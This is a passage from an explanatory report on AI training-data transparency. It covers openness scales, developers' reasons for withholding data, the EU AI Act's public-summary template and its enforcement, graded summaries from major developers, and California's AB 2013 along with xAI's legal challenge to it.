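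DeepSeek, a Chinese company, leaves out details about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes its statement that DeepSeek-R1's base model was trained on "plain web pages and e-books." DeepSeek does not say whether it collected the e-books itself or took them from an existing dataset. It also does not name its web crawler, the program that collects pages, and a user who asked for the name on the company's code page got no answer. Someone checking for pirated books could tell that the training data included books, but not which ones or where they came from.

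More recent evidence suggests that this is normal. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an analysis of sixteen notable open releases found that none came with the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative. This non-profit organization maintains the standard definition of open source software and has written a separate definition for AI. To meet the AI definition, a developer has to release the weights, the code and detailed information about the data, but not necessarily the data itself. The information has three parts:

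- a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share;
- a list of the public training data and where to get it;
- a list of the training data that third parties can supply, and where to get it.

The Index's replicability indicator covers only the two lists, so a developer could earn that point but fail the Open Source Initiative's test by not describing its private data.

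It is hard to tell how strictly Mozilla judged the sixteen releases. The ten criteria it prints beneath its finding come from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source *software* and do not mention training data. The finding is still believable, since so few companies in the Index describe their data in any detail.

Some models are fully open. Mozilla's report also mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a summary of a workshop on open source, lists Apertus among the few truly open models, along with OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. The workshop participants did not yet consider any of these models to be at the frontier.

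### Grading what developers release

The Index mostly measures what a company tells the public, while other rankings grade what it releases. One of these is the European Open Source AI Index, hosted by Radboud University in the Netherlands. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) explain that it grew out of a comparison they started in July 2023, which soon covered more than 50 models. Users can look up, for example, which developers provide both source code and scientific documentation.

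The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework is another. It grades 17 components from across a model's development, which the analyst firm RedMonk contrasts with a simpler scale that the G7 countries' digital ministers approved in May 2026. The G7 (2026) scale has four tiers:

| Tier | Weights and code to run the model | Training code | Training data | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
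| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All of it, or detailed information about any part that is legally or technically impossible to share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

The last tier would include Meta's Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October 2026 under a license with commercial restrictions.

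Apertus and DeepSeek-R1 show how the two approaches differ. Apertus belongs in the G7's top tier if Mozilla's description of it is right. DeepSeek-R1 belongs in the third tier because it has downloadable weights and a permissive license, but DeepSeek has not released its training data. The European Open Source AI Index notes that DeepSeek also withheld 1.5 million example instructions that it used to refine an earlier version of the model. DeepSeek says it used some of the data from that stage to train R1 too. The Model Openness Framework should also rank Apertus above R1, since Apertus comes with data and training code that R1 lacks.

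DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 on the Transparency Index and earned none of the four points in the table of IBM's answers. Apertus has no score because the team assesses only companies. Going by the rules for those four indicators, it should earn the points for data replicability, external data access and code access. It would earn the fourth only if its developers had measured the overlap for every test they reported. Releasing the data would not be enough, although it lets others measure the overlap.

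Apertus could also lose points on Transparency Index indicators that have nothing to do with checking its results, such as those on a model's monthly users, its largest business customers and its developer's protection for whistleblowers. A fully open model could therefore score lower than IBM, which lets only an auditor and a subsidiary see its complete training data. For someone who wants to reproduce a model or search its training data, a list of what the developer released is more useful than the Index score. The Index is more useful for finding out how a company handles misuse or reports security incidents. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, makes a similar distinction in its Openness Index by scoring availability and transparency separately.

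Grades for released material are limited because a developer can reach the G7's top tier without anyone testing whether its code and data produce its weights. Counts of code links in conference papers have a similar limit.

### Does "open source AI" have to include the data?

The Open Source Initiative does not require developers to release the training data for a model to count as open source, provided that they describe the data well enough. People who disagree can point out that "open source" software is software that anyone can study and change. A model gets much of its behavior from its training data, so someone who has only the weights and the code lacks part of what they would need to study or change the model.

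A description of a dataset also cannot replace the data for some purposes, such as searching for test questions. A list of web addresses is better, but pages change and disappear, so a dataset rebuilt from the list may differ from the original.

However, developers may be allowed to train on data that they are not allowed to publish, such as patient records or licensed articles. IBM says it does not distribute its training data because of licensing restrictions. If the term "open source" required releasing all training data, a hospital that published everything except its patients' records could never use the term for its model.

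The G7's scale is a compromise that lets developers with a good reason to withhold data keep the label "Open Source AI" and creates a higher tier for those who release everything. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft the text, says the scale is stricter than the Initiative's own definition because developers may withhold data only when sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

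Under that exception, a developer that trained on pirated books could truthfully say that the law forbids it to share them. It would then have to describe where the books came from, and an honest description would expose the piracy. But the G7 document is not binding and makes no one responsible for checking.

*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) calls the meaning of "open source AI" unsettled but recommends that the European Union act anyway. It proposes making the Open Source Initiative's definition the minimum standard for public funding and rewarding developers who go further under the Model Openness Framework. If Mozilla's analysis is right, none of the sixteen releases it examined would meet that minimum.

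## Why do developers withhold training data, and have laws changed that?

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware, the training method and how the company had built the dataset. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4." Critics of the industry say developers also fear copyright lawsuits, and privacy law is a fourth reason. Each reason justifies withholding some information, but none covers everything that developers withhold.

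The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Most of the largest developers have begun to do so, many only when the EU was about to gain the power to fine them. Their summaries still don't name most of the data's sources.

### The reasons and the replies

Developers use expensive trial and error to find out which data make a model better, and a competitor who knew the results could skip that work. xAI, which makes the Grok models, makes this argument in a lawsuit against California. It told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic describing its training data as a "proprietary mix".

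Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European policy group, replies that developers have little left to hide, because all the big ones train their core models on roughly the same public data and their lists of websites would be nearly identical. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it until the developers publish their lists. The argument also applies only to public data. Developers can still differ in the archives they license, the examples they pay experts to write, the pages they filter out and the proportions they use. Competition is therefore a good reason to keep code and the exact data mix private, but a poor reason to hide the names of large websites.

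Developers don't usually say that they withhold data to avoid copyright lawsuits, so that explanation comes mostly from their critics. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, say that developers became more secretive partly to "skirt liability." Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, also thinks that copyright lawsuits have encouraged secrecy. Anthropic settled one case, over pirated books, for $1.5 billion. A developer could argue that courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is legal, so publishing a full list of its data would invite expensive claims over training that the courts might later allow.

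That explains the secrecy but is a weak justification for it, because copyright holders need the list of works used to find out whether they have a claim. Copyright gives developers a sound reason not to republish other people's books and articles, but not to hide the titles.

Privacy is a stronger argument for withholding the data themselves. Anthropic says in its policy on model training that it may train on personal data, including data about people who have never registered for its services. Publishing the whole dataset would make that information public, along with conversations that users had agreed to share only with the company. Privacy could also be a reason to withhold the weights if a model can repeat private text from its training data. But it isn't a reason to withhold a description of the sources, which people need if they want to object to the use of their data.

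The safety argument is mainly about weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. Regulators share this concern. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the European Commission wants to know how leading developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Training code for a very capable model could also help someone build another one, and a few documents, such as instructions for making weapons, may be dangerous in themselves. A list of websites seems much less likely to help anyone misuse a model. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did not explain why safety concerns applied to a description of the dataset.

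| Reason | Data | Code | Weights | Description of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Yes | Yes | Yes | The exact mix, but not well-known sources |
| Copyright | Yes, for other people's works | No | Only if the model can repeat them | No |
| Personal data | Yes | No | Only if the model can repeat them | No |
| Misuse | Only dangerous material | For very capable models | For very capable models | No |

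### Access for vetted outsiders

A developer could also let a few trusted people inspect its data without publishing it. OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to give more technical details to outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. IBM lets an auditing firm see its data. An auditor could search the data for test questions or pirated books and publish only the results, which would reveal few trade secrets and no private text.

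The public would then have to trust the auditor, because other researchers cannot repeat the search. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one. A regulator would be more independent. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees large models, can demand documents and run its own evaluations. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Euractiv reports that the Commission has also asked developers how much access they give outside evaluators.

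These powers don't amount to an audit of the training data, however. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the AI Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a developer trained on specific content.

### What the EU requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, a category that largely overlaps with foundation models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Open-weight and open-source models are not exempt. The duty began on August 2, 2025 for new models, but developers have until August 2, 2027 for models already on the market. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warned that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to gain time.

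Developers have to use the template that the Commission published in July 2025. It asks for:

- the amount of text, images, audio and video, each within one of three broad ranges, and the latest date of collection;
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind;
- whether the developer licensed data from copyright holders, and what kind of data, but not from whom;
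- a general description of other private datasets, and their names only if these are already public;
- the names of the developer's web crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of website domains by amount of content (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer);
- whether the developer used data from its users or from other AI models;
- how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

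The European Commission chose this level of detail as a compromise with trade secrecy. A developer doesn't have to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they collected material from a particular site. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticizes the template for requiring too little.

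### The first summaries

For the first year the Commission could not enforce the duty, and the best-known developers largely ignored it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries through search engines, AI search tools, model pages, companies' legal pages and technical reports. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They then looked for other developers in the European Open Source AI Index.

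By January 20, 2026, they had found four summaries, all for small or open models: Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Swiss model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and the image generator Bria 3.2. They also found a similar but unlabeled document for Microsoft's Phi-4. In March they reported that the leading developers had still published no summaries.

To grade the documents, the team wrote 242 questions, each about one piece of information. An answer scored 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 if it was not, and important questions counted for more. The scores went into two totals, "transparency" (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and "usefulness" (whether people can find and understand it). Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%.

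These scores mostly measure how well a developer filled in the form. The team could not check the answers because it had no access to the training data. A developer can also score highly while disclosing very little. Bria scored 100% for transparency in every section on data sources because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires almost no information about licensed data. One person scored each document and a second verified the scores, so there was no independent second set to compare. Still, small teams managed to fill in the form properly, which answers one objection to the law.

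### What large developers have published since

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The number of summaries rose quickly around that date. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), dated August 7. By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. Some of the growth comes from new models and longer searching, but the large developers did change their behavior, because the team had looked specifically for their summaries. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the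 first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before enforcement began. The prospect of a fine seems to have led large developers to publish summaries when the legal duty alone had not.

The Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries, including these:

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
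| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Even a C+ may be too high. The Lab gave OpenAI 73% for transparency about crawled data in its assessment of GPT-5.5 (2026), although OpenAI had not properly supplied the list of domains. It gave OpenAI 24% for usefulness in the same section.

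The summaries leave out specifics about the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI doesn't say which of the archive's many dated versions it used. Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of sites, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals." Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also lists kinds of sites and adds that they include addresses ending in ".com, .org, and .net."

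The companies' answers are hard to reconcile with the template, which calls for a list of the top 10% of domains and gives "example.com" as the format. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also promises copyright holders a list. The companies may still have some legal basis for their answers, because the Commission's notice describes the domain list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form," which could suggest that a description is enough.

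The summaries do contain some information. OpenAI names three of its older models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 on some users' chats and on text from physical documents it had acquired. Copyright holders can also learn the name of each company's crawler and block it in future, but the name doesn't help them find out what the crawler has already collected.

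The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. Four are from IBM and two from Writer, although both companies did well on the 2025 Transparency Index. The list is provisional, and some of these models may not need their own summary, since the rules let closely related models share one.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers who had published no summary. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one and can then be fined. It matters more whether the Commission will also pursue companies that filled in the form vaguely, because most of the large ones now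 fall into that group.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. It applies to companies that build a model and to those that substantially modify or fine-tune one, as Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) points out. Developers must post a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, and when it collected them. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law.

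PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions in their first summaries and left out details that companies consider competitively sensitive. OpenAI's single summary for all its systems mentions public material, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Orr objects that copyright holders cannot tell from it whether OpenAI used their work.

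OpenAI's two summaries are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI says in its California summary that it began collecting data around 2018, but in its EU summary it says that the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra date from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

xAI wants the courts to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, that the law is too vague, and that making a company reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state has more freedom to require. It adds that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish.

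On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets less protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, which heard the case on November 18. One judge asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. No ruling had emerged by early December. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a decision would leave the constitutional questions open.

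xAI's position is awkward, because it has meanwhile published EU summaries for two Grok models, and the EU template asks for more detail about websites than California does. Still, xAI's vague answers in Europe cannot show that a detailed summary would be harmless to its business.

### Would better lists be enough?

Orr argues that these laws require the wrong thing, because a list of contents shows what is in a dataset but not why the developer included it or what the developer rejected. For example, outsiders don't know how the web crawlers run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI choose which pages to collect. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sources. Documentation written afterwards also tends to present improvised decisions as a tidy story, so readers never learn that the developer could have decided differently. Martino Lena similarly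 objects that developers don't have to disclose how they decided what counts as safe or when to stop safety testing.

Orr's objection holds for anyone who wants to understand a model's biases or rebuild its dataset, but it matters less to an author who only needs to know whether the dataset contains a pirated copy of their book. Reasons are also harder to check than contents, because an auditor can compare a list with the data, but nobody could disprove a company's flattering explanation of its choices. The large developers have not yet said what is in their datasets, so the lists would still be necessary even if developers also had to give their reasons.

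Even a perfect EU summary would not let a researcher reproduce a model. The template's middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The template also doesn't require the exact data mix, the training code or the settings. Researchers may be able to reproduce Apertus, but only because its developers released the data and code as well.

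A perfect summary would not reveal train-test overlap either. Suppose a developer named the exact version of Common Crawl it used. A researcher could search that version for the test questions, but the developer might have filtered out the pages that contain them or collected the same questions elsewhere. The list of domains doesn't show which pages the developer used, and it leaves out up to 90% of the sites. Without the data, researchers still wouldn't know the share of questions that the model memorized (*m* in the earlier example).

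A summary can still help researchers avoid the problem. Developers use the template to give the latest date on which they collected training data. Questions written after that date, like the newer papers in Alizadeh and colleagues' test, cannot have been in the data. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that "some data" were "collected no later than 6 August 2026," which leaves unclear whether the company collected other data later.
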